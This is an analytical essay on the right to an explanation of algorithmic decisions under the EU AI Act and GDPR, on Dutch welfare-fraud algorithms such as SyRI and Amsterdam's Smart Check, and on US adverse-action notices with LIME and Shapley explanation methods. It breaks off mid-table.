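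Interpreting an output requires less information than explaining it. A nurse can interpret a temperature of 39 degrees without knowing what caused the fever. The provider could do much to meet Article 13 by stating that scores run from 0 to 100, that most people who scored above 70 were still in the job a year later, and that the program makes more mistakes about applicants with foreign qualifications. The recruiter could then use the score sensibly, but he could not tell the woman why she got 41. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output, so a provider whose system has no such ability may have nothing to describe.

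Article 13 also ties the degree of transparency to what providers and deployers need to meet their duties under Section 3 of Chapter III. Those duties do not include the one in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Parliament's version linked the two articles by requiring an explanation "pursuant to Article 13(1)", but the final text has no such reference. Hospes and colleagues argue that the link survives, because a deployer cannot explain a system that it cannot interpret. Their premise is true, but it does not oblige the provider to supply more than Article 13 requires.

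The provider's technical documentation must set out the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimises for and the relevance of its parameters. This file is for the authorities and the bodies that certify systems, and the Act gives neither the employer nor the applicant a right to see it. So the deployer owes the explanation but lacks most of the information needed to write it, which the provider holds. The July amendment tightened the rules on sharing information and technical access, but as Legal 500 describes them, they help a company that itself becomes the provider of a high-risk system, so an ordinary customer gains little.

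Much of this gap depends on the employer's access to the program. If the employer can run it as often as it likes, it can resubmit the woman's CV with the two missing years filled in and see whether the score rises. After CK's case, telling her the result could be enough under the GDPR. The test works even for a large language model, though it may need several runs if the model gives different answers to the same input. An employer that buys scores one at a time cannot run the test unless its contract allows it. A large employer can insist on such a term, while a small one will probably have to accept the provider's standard conditions.

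### Who can check the answer

The applicant cannot check what the company tells her. She can complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act and can examine the provider's documentation. Since July, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents through that authority. The legal scholar writing for AlgoSoc suggested asking a national court for the technical documentation and the system's logs. That might be easier than arguing about Article 86, but few rejected applicants will go to court to find out why they were rejected.

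Complaints need an authority to receive them, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), several member states had yet to appoint all their authorities around the time of the July amendment, a year after the deadline. Penalties are also uncertain, because Article 86 is not on the Act's list of duties whose breach can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover. Member states have to set their own penalties for it, except in cases that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, where the amendment allows the office to fine any breach of the Act.

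### Where Article 86 gives way

Article 86(2) lets EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, make exceptions to the right to an explanation. Article 86(3) limits it more, since the right exists only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

The GDPR is the main other law that may already provide this right. BEUC reads Article 86 as not applying where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. The words "only to the extent" also allow a reading under which a person can still use Article 86 to get whatever the GDPR doesn't provide, such as an account of what the human reviewer did. The overlap is large on either reading, and the AlgoSoc piece therefore expected Article 86 to add only limited protection. It identified two gaps that the article could fill. The first is decisions in which software plays only a part, as when a public body uses an algorithm to pick out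 possible fraud and officials then investigate. The second is decisions that use no personal data, such as those based on anonymised location records.

In consumer credit, Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive fills much of the first gap left for Article 86. It applies when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, whether or not a person makes the final decision. A consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and have the lender review the decision. The directive required member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

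A woman whose bank refuses her a car loan after an employee has looked at her score would therefore use the directive, and she would be better off. The lender has to explain the assessment itself rather than just name the score, and she also gets a review, which Article 86 does not offer. Article 86 still matters for people the directive does not cover, such as a self-employed plumber who wants a loan for a van. He is not acting as a consumer, but Annex III covers his credit score because he is a natural person. If a loan officer weighed the score together with his accounts, the GDPR might not help him either.

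Dirutigliano and Baldini point out that couriers and drivers who work through apps have a right to human review, including an explanation, under Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive. That leaves Article 86 to cover mostly ordinary employment, education, insurance and public services, in cases where a person takes part in the decision.

### Whether anyone can use the right yet

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU had published an amending regulation that postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, because standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation was part of the same Digital Omnibus package as the proposed changes to the GDPR but was much quicker to pass. The Commission had wanted the date to depend on when standards became available, but Parliament and the Council rejected this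 and fixed the dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

Articles 13 and 14 are in the postponed sections, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended list of dates does not mention it. Going by that list alone, the applicant could have demanded her explanation from August 2026, more than a year before the provider has to make its output interpretable.

Two arguments point the other way. The first is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, Article 6(2), is in one of the postponed sections. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly and that the annex already exists. The second argument is harder to answer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 only if the design changes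 significantly from that date. Operators include deployers, and every system in use today falls under this rule. On this reading, nobody can use Article 86 before that date.

The starting date of Article 86 is unsettled, as no judgment or official guidance on it has emerged, but someone who relied on the article today would probably have the weaker case. A claimant might object that recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation presents the exemption chiefly as relief for providers, and that a company can explain one decision without redesigning anything. But the article that contains the exemption also covers deployers, and a recital cannot override it.

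Guidance may not come soon. As of 20 November 2026, the Commission had not adopted its final guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Its draft does confirm that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the category. The amended Act directs the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the duty to make output interpretable. It does not name Article 86 as a topic, despite BEUC's request.

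The exemption for existing systems has no end date for private companies, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. Under recital 39, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market, so an employer that buys an unchanged program in 2031 could still be exempt if the provider first sold it in 2027. A significant change in the system's design ends the exemption. Providers often retrain their models on newer data, and if retraining does not count as such a change, many rejected applicants will have no right under Article 86 for years after 2027.

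## The SyRI judgment and Dutch public-sector algorithms since 2020

The Dutch government's SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (system risk indication), compared the records of several public bodies to pick out people whom officials should investigate for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. It could mark people as possible fraudsters without telling them, whereas CK and the rejected job applicant at least knew they had been turned down and so had a reason to ask questions. In February 2020 The Hague District Court held that the legislation behind SyRI had no binding effect (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

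### How SyRI worked

The minister of social affairs ran SyRI when public bodies such as municipalities, the tax administration and the immigration service jointly requested it. A decree listed 17 categories of data they could supply, including work, tax, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and past fines. The judges remarked that it was hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside these categories.

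The processing had two stages. A foundation that handles data for the municipalities first combined the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and ran the coded records through a risk model. It then decoded the records the model had flagged and passed them to the labour inspectorate, where analysts decided which people were worth investigating. The minister issued a risk report on each of those people.

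A risk report did not by itself stop anyone's benefit, but it could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. Nobody had to tell the person it was about. She could ask whether the register contained a report on her, but she first had to suspect that it did. The only notice the law required was an announcement in the Government Gazette when a project began.

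During the case, the State explained that each risk indicator in the model carried points, and that less likely indicators tended to carry more. The model flagged anyone whose total reached a cut-off officials had set in advance. The government had given parliament a few examples of indicators, such as renting several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood while registering several vehicles in a short time, or having a bank account that the tax office knew about but the welfare office did not. Such a model works like the bank's scorecard and is no harder to read.

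### A simple model that nobody could check

The State told the court that SyRI compared existing facts using a "simple decision tree". The claimants, a group of civil society organisations supported by the trade union federation FNV, said it used deep learning (large neural networks that learn their own patterns) and data mining. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, had described it in terms similar to the claimants'.

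The judgment does not support describing SyRI as a machine-learning system, though people still sometimes do. Relying on what ministers had told parliament, the judges assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning or data mining at the time. The legislation left room for both, however, so they called SyRI "in line with" self-learning systems. That phrase has probably caused some of the confusion, because it describes what the law would have allowed.

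The judges could only assume this because the State had withheld the risk model and its indicators and given them no other way to check its description. The State argued that citizens who knew the indicators could adjust their behaviour. The judges called the withholding a deliberate choice. They could not see what steps the decision tree contained, how officials had built it, or how the inspectorate had tested whether the indicators pointed to fraud.

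If the State's description was accurate, a person could have worked through SyRI's whole calculation in a few minutes, which would meet Lipton's strict test for an interpretable model. The State could therefore have explained the model but chose not to, so SyRI is a poor example of modern software that is too complex to explain.

Because of this secrecy, the judges found it difficult to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, and people whom the model had not flagged could not find out whether officials had used their data properly. The court also could not rule out discrimination. The State admitted that it had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts. The claimants argued that heavier checks in a poor neighbourhood turn up more irregularities, which then seem to justify the neighbourhood's reputation. The judges did not think the choice of districts was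 unlawful in itself, but they saw a risk that the model would link people to fraud because of low income or an immigrant background. Without seeing the indicators, they could not tell whether the safeguards removed that risk. The analysts' review did not reassure them either, because the State also kept secret how the analysts made their final selection.

Two authors had joined the case as individual claimants, but the court declared their claims inadmissible because they had not shown any concrete link between their own lives and the data in SyRI. That would have been hard for almost anyone to show, since the law did not require officials to tell people that SyRI had processed their data. The case went ahead because Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of the people they represent.

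### What the court decided under Article 8

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A state may interfere with it only in accordance with the law, for one of several listed aims, including the country's economic wellbeing, and only as far as necessary in a democratic society. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life.

The court accepted much of the State's argument. It agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need, citing uncontested estimates of 153 million euros in social security fraud and between 500 million and a billion euros in welfare fraud. It rejected the claimants' argument that stricter checks on applications would make SyRI unnecessary, and it thought the government should use new technology against fraud.

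The SyRI legislation failed because it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and intruding on private life. The court interpreted Article 8 in light of the GDPR's principles, including transparency and the rule that organisations should use no more data than they need. Besides the secrecy, it objected that nobody independent reviewed a project as a whole before it began. Each participating body judged only whether its own data were necessary, and the steering group that advised the minister was made up of organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The government had also made no separate data protection assessment for each project, although the court knew of only five projects under the legislation.

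The judges found that the legislation provided neither insight into the risk model nor "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". They did not say that the State had to publish the model, and their wording leaves room for a new law under which the indicators remain secret but an independent body inspects them before each project. The claimants won the case but did not learn from the judgment how SyRI worked. They had asked for the risk models from two projects, and the court refused because the claimants could use a separate administrative procedure and because the unlawfulness of the legislation did not oblige the State to hand over the models.

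The court did not decide the main GDPR question, whether issuing a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22, because Article 8 ECHR was enough to settle the case. It did find that a report significantly affected a person even if no investigation followed. The court also left open whether the legislation was clear enough to be a proper legal basis.

The SCHUFA judgment of 2023 has made the Article 22 question easier to answer. A court could now find that the model had in effect made the decision if the analysts nearly always followed it. But that would require knowing how often they departed from it, which the State did not publish either.

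### The childcare benefits scandal and other hidden scores

A worse affair came to light in 2019, while the SyRI case was before the court. The national government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of people who claimed childcare benefits, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

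The risk model from the childcare scandal appears to have had other uses. For Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, journalists obtained plans for neighbourhood fraud investigations under the steering group that also advised the minister on SyRI. The plans mentioned a model that the national benefits authorities used to flag suspicious addresses, and the journalists later confirmed that it was the childcare model. They also found lists of indicators, under which a woman could attract attention because she was single and had a baby while on welfare, or because her partner lived abroad. Neither fact is evidence of fraud, and having a partner abroad is much more common among people with an immigrant background. Nobody has shown that SyRI used these indicators, but they explain why the judges wanted to see the ones it did use.

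Even a very simple model can go unexamined for years. More than 20 years ago, Dutch municipalities began using the Fraud Scorecard, which gave welfare applicants points for crude factors such as education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. It was phased out nationally in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* showed that several municipalities kept using another program with the same calculation. Anyone who saw the spreadsheet could have objected to it, but the journalists needed four months of freedom-of-information requests to get it.

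Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, since suspended, to give every welfare recipient a score between 0 and 1. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), the model took 315 inputs, including language skills and caseworkers' subjective impressions. Between 2017 and 2021 officials referred the highest-scoring 10 percent of recipients for investigation. The city told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups more often. The journalists' own tests found bias against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

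### The national algorithm register

Parliament's main response to hidden algorithms was to seek a public list of them. The government launched this list, the Algorithm Register, in 2022, partly because of a parliamentary motion. An entry has fields for the algorithm's purpose, the data it uses, the role of human staff, and any assessment of its effects on privacy or human rights. The public body that uses the algorithm writes the entry, and some bodies leave fields empty.

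The Algorithm Register grew from 675 entries at the start of 2025 to 1,000 by that September. On 5 June 2026, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 entries and 513 affiliated organisations. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43, while Maastricht, Dordrecht and Deventer had joined but published none. A resident of Maastricht cannot tell from the register whether the city uses no algorithms or has not yet described them.

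National agencies have begun to count the algorithms they use. Papers sent to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, show that the tax administration had found 84 algorithms with a considerable effect on people. It had dealt with 39 of them and, after combining some, published 35 entries. The benefits office, which pays childcare benefits, did not plan to register its algorithms until 2026. The agency that supports Dutch businesses identified 38 and told parliament that it had published 13.

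No law requires public bodies to register their algorithms. A large majority of the Tweede Kamer adopted a motion asking the national government to register every new high-risk algorithm and test it against human rights, the trade magazine Computable reported. In September 2025 Eddie van Marum, the state secretary responsible for digital government, answered a request to look into a statutory duty by telling members that he did not think the time was right for one (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). A ministry memo in the Officiële bekendmakingen (2025), the government's official publications, gives the reasons: officials expected a duty to slow registration down, take a great deal of time and money, and require a costly supervisory body.

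Van Marum preferred to turn the government's guidance on algorithms into standards that auditors can apply, with public bodies answering to their elected councils for the results. Government departments had also promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The memo's concern about cost is reasonable, but the register needs a supervisor to check that its entries are true, whether or not registration is compulsory. Van Marum seems to have recognised this, as he asked the government's audit service to examine the quality and completeness of the entries.

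### Who may see the selection criteria

The State continued to use its argument for hiding SyRI's indicators after SyRI ended. In a paper for the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, the government accepted that exceptions can limit full transparency and gave the example of people "gaming" an automated risk selection.

The severity of this problem depends on the indicator and on how much officials disclose. Someone with undeclared savings could move them if she learned that a particular type of account attracts attention, but she could not change how often she had applied for benefits. A list of the kinds of data a model uses would help a fraudster little, while the exact points and the cut-off would let her calculate how much she could hide. Some inspectors already disclose the general method. For example, the Algorithm Register lists a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate decide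 which new care providers to look at first.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has coordinated the supervision of risky algorithms since 2023. It has set out in a letter to the cabinet when it thinks algorithmic risk selection is compatible with Article 22 of the GDPR, the question that the SyRI judges left open. According to the member of parliament Six Dijkstra (2025), in *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra*, the authority has four conditions:

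- the public body regularly checks for discrimination and corrects it
- a person has a meaningful part in the process
- selection does not automatically bring other considerable consequences
- the people affected can know enough about the selection

SyRI, as the court described it, would have failed the last condition, and nobody could have determined whether it met the first. But "enough" is vague, and a city could probably meet the condition by telling applicants which data count without giving the weights. The authority, rather than applicants, would then check the weights, much as it checks a credit agency's formula after CK's case.

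Rules on publication are still developing. Van Marum's letter mentioned separate work on algorithmic decision-making and on automated selection, which he expected to affect the register. In 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published a framework for assessing risk profiling, and the Court of Audit examined the government's risk models.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do what the State had not done with SyRI. When a resident applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would replace the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them.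 It estimated that this would save 2.4 million euros a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

For Smart Check, its welfare fraud algorithm, Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine. This type of model learns a separate curve for each input, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk score, and adds up the results. A reader can see how much an applicant's assets contributed to her score, which an ordinary tree ensemble does not show directly. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Smart Check used 15 inputs, including earlier benefit applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, along with postal codes, which can reveal ethnic background indirectly.

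The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from the judgements of the caseworkers it was meant to improve on. City officials admitted that the label "worthy of investigation" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

#### Choosing a definition of fairness

Testing the model for bias required a definition of fairness, and the definitions disagreed. The results of the first version for applicants with and without Dutch nationality show how:

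| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with sound applications whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the third one listed, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications in the test and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation. With that difference, no realistic model can treat both groups equally on every measure. If the city had flagged 50 of every 100 applicants in each group, at least three of the Dutch flags would have been wrong, while all 50 of the non-Dutch flags could have been right.

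Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice is defensible, since an innocent applicant suffers from an investigation however accurate the flags are on average. But it is also political, and elected councillors had little part in it. The Green councillor Elisabeth IJmker told the investigation that the council heard about Smart Check only in the month the city planned to start its pilot.

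#### Bias, correction and the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

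Smart Check had no input for nationality, so its bias must have come from other inputs that differed by nationality. Someone reading the curves for assets and addresses would have seen nothing objectionable. To find the problem, the city needed to compare outcomes by nationality, which it had deliberately kept out of the model.

The data scientists corrected the training data by changing how much each past case counted. Among cases worthy of investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and they did the reverse for the other cases. The gap between the nationalities almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the journalists later found that the correction had widened the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not tested for.

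According to Lighthouse Reports, the live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications between June and August 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants.

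A plausible explanation for the excess of flags is that half of the cases used to train the model deserved investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold to reduce the number of flags. Nobody has convincingly explained why the bias changed direction. Smart Check's readable design did not help with this question, because the curves show how the model treats an input but not how applicants differ from one year to the next.

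The project manager, Paul de Koning, and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project instead. He later told councillors that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated the project's cost at about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for the consultancy Deloitte.

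#### Whether stopping was right

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff. The objection is a good one, and Amsterdam has not fully answered it. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. Even so, the pilot gave the city no reason to switch, because the model was about as accurate as the caseworkers and biased in a similar direction, so it would only have added costs.

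Others thought the city should never have started. Its Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the designers to drop age and several other inputs but still rejected the project in March 2022. Its members argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so profiling every applicant was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants and women fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women. He was right, and a pilot of 1,600 applications would include too few people in such subgroups to show whether the model treated them fairly.

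Better explanations would probably not have persuaded these critics. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition to using AI in this way.

### What outsiders could find out

People can debate Smart Check in such detail because Amsterdam let outsiders examine it. Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, three months before publishing its investigation of Rotterdam. Amsterdam complied at once, whereas such requests had taken months or years in other cities. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that the GDPR prevented the journalists from receiving applicants' records, so they wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data. The journalists received only the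 totals for groups such as women or parents.

Unlike the list of 25 comparable people in CK's case, this method reveals discrimination without exposing individuals. But it depends on the city's honesty. Lighthouse Reports acknowledged that officials could have sent false figures, though it saw no sign that they had. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. An authority with the power to inspect the data could have checked the figures itself.

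The Algorithm Register gives a much worse account of the same system. Its entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and is marked "out of use", but it still describes the pilot as under way. It lists the expected advantages, including that the model judges applications better than staff and treats almost all groups more equally than before. The pilot showed neither advantage, and the entry does not give its results. A resident who read only the register would conclude that Amsterdam had given up a fairer and more accurate system for no stated reason.

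In other countries, outsiders often learn far less about public-sector algorithms. Amnesty International studied the Danish welfare authority's fraud-control algorithms from May 2022 to April 2024. The IT company NNIT develops them to the specifications of ATP, a public body that works with the authority. Amnesty's researchers write in an account for the journalism network GIJN that NNIT cited confidentiality and did not describe its contract or any human rights checks it had made. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, did answer Lighthouse Reports' questions about its own model, and confirmed that it had never audited the model for bias.

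## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States and the methods that compute them

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give her its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. In 1976, Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. The duty applies whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision, whereas a European applicant relying on the GDPR must show that a machine in effect decided. Lenders give this information in a letter called an adverse-action notice, which they must also send when they close an account or refuse to raise a credit limit.

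Congress required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit so that they would be less likely to discriminate, and so that applicants could correct mistakes or improve their chances next time.

### What the notice must contain

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, publishes this rule in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons, and may not just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score.

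Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored" and must include every principal one. The number of reasons is not fixed, but the bureau thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. If the age of an applicant's car lowered her score, the lender must name it, even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

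An American lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant would know that her time at her address mattered, but not whether another year there would help. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires a company to explain the procedure it applied, which is more than an American lender has to do.

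Many lenders score an application first and pass doubtful cases to an employee. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the scoring system. If the score fell into a grey band between approval and refusal and an employee then refused the application, the reasons must come from both stages. If a bankruptcy triggered an automatic refusal, the lender must tell the applicant so.

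The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. Under the bureau's commentary, this disclosure does not satisfy ECOA. The key factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused the loan for another reason.

### The circulars of 2022 and 2023

By 2022 some lenders were using models that their own staff could not understand. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing credit whatever technology they used, even if an algorithm made those reasons hard or impossible to identify. A lender therefore could not use a complex algorithm if that prevented it from giving accurate reasons, and it could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own methods.

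In an endnote, the bureau pointed out that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". It did not ban these methods or approve any of them.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders not to choose the closest reason on its sample form's checklist if the real reason was not listed. If an algorithm refused someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason to give. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to name the type of shop rather than write "purchasing history". The bureau cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that a card company had reduced limits for customers who used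 pawn shops and night clubs.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025 and shows no reinstatement. They were among 67 documents the bureau withdrew that day. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

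The withdrawal did not change lenders' legal duties, because the circulars were policy statements and imposed no legal requirements of their own. The duty to give accurate and specific reasons comes from the Act, the regulation and the official commentary, none of which makes an exception for complex models. A lender that cannot identify its reasons is therefore still in breach. But applicants no longer have a regulator ready to say so, and a court would have to reach that conclusion itself. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice for consumer lawyers on using the withdrawn guidance in litigation.

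A 2026 amendment to Regulation B may matter more. The bureau published it on 22 April, and it took effect on 21 July, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*. The rule removes liability for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others without any intent to discriminate. Under the new commentary, a neutral-looking practice breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy to advantage or disadvantage people with a protected characteristic. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the duty to give reasons among the core changes.

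This change to Regulation B makes an accurate notice less useful. An applicant who learned that her type of employment had counted against her could once have argued that the factor hurt women more than men. She now has to argue that the lender intended that effect, which a letter with four short reasons will rarely reveal. She can still use the Fair Housing Act if the loan is for a home, and the rule does not affect state laws. Proxies also remain a concern. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported in November that the Federal Reserve had warned lenders about rent and employment records for this reason.

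From 1 January 2027, Colorado's requirements will go beyond the federal notice. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks there will have to disclose that they used AI, show refused customers all the data it used, and give them a way to correct errors, such as a wrong address. However, a list of the data will not show customers which entries affected the decision.

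### Reasons from a points scorecard

Scorecards make the duty to give reasons fairly easy to meet. Suppose a lender awards up to 100 points for payment record, 80 for low debts and 40 for time at the applicant's address, and lends to anyone with at least 150. If one applicant gets 55, 30 and 15, her total is 100, so the lender refuses her.

It still has to decide which factors were the principal reasons. She scored lowest on time at her address, but few points were available there. The bureau's commentary accepts two ways of choosing, and both compare her with other people. The lender can look for the factors on which she fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. With invented averages, the results are:

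| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 55 | 75 | 20 | 85 | 30 |
| Debts | 30 | 45 | 15 | 70 | 40 |
| Time at address | 15 | 32 | 17 | 35 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 152 | 52 | 190 | 90 |

The bureau lets the lender compare the applicant either with people who barely passed or with all applicants. If the lender gives two reasons, it will name her payment record and her time at her address under the first method, and her debts and her payment record under the second.

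The choice of comparison could affect what she does next. If she had no debts, she would get the full 80 points for that factor and pass with exactly 150. Yet a letter based on the just-passed comparison might not mention debts, and she could spend years repairing her payment record instead. Anyone with the scorecard can see that clearing her debts would be enough, but the lender does not have to send it to her.

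### Three methods for a model that nobody can read

A model made of 500 decision trees has no table of points to compare. The lender can see the applicant's inputs and the predicted risk, but has to work out which inputs were responsible. Researchers have developed several methods for this, three of which are especially common.

#### LIME

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). To explain one decision, the software makes thousands of altered copies of the application, for instance with a higher income or smaller debts, and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a short linear formula that predicts the opaque model's answers as closely as possible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

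LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). The opaque model is f, π gives more weight to similar copies, L measures how badly g imitates f on the weighted copies, and Ω penalises complexity in g.

LIME can give very different explanations of the same decision, without any mistake in the calculation, depending on how similar the copies have to be to the applicant. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.7 for anyone who owes more than $10,000 and 0.3 for everyone else, and an applicant owes $14,000. If LIME uses only copies within $2,000 of her debt, the model gives them all 0.7, the fitted line is flat, and debt seems not to matter. If it uses copies up to $10,000 away, debt seems to matter a great deal.

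#### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a team's winnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted the idea to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and their software, SHAP, is one of the most widely used explanation tools. It treats the model's inputs as the team and divides among them the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and that of a reference group.

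Let v(S) be the predicted risk when only the inputs in the set S take the applicant's values and the rest come from the reference group. With n inputs, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The last bracket is the change in risk when i joins the set. The fraction in front averages this change over every order in which the inputs could join. The shares add up to the difference in risk, a property researchers call completeness.

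Suppose a model uses only income and credit history, and a lender refuses an applicant whose predicted risk is 0.7. The lender first uses all its applicants as the reference group, and their average predicted risk is 0.1. With her income and their histories, the average is 0.3. With her history and their incomes, it is 0.2. Replacing their incomes with hers therefore raises the risk by 0.2 if done first (0.3 − 0.1) and by 0.5 if done second (0.7 − 0.2), so income's share is the average of the two, 0.35. Replacing their histories with hers raises it by 0.1 if done first and by 0.4 if done second, so history's share is 0.25.

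The lender could equally well use applicants who only just passed. In this example many of them have low incomes and got through because of good credit histories. The numbers change as follows:

| | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
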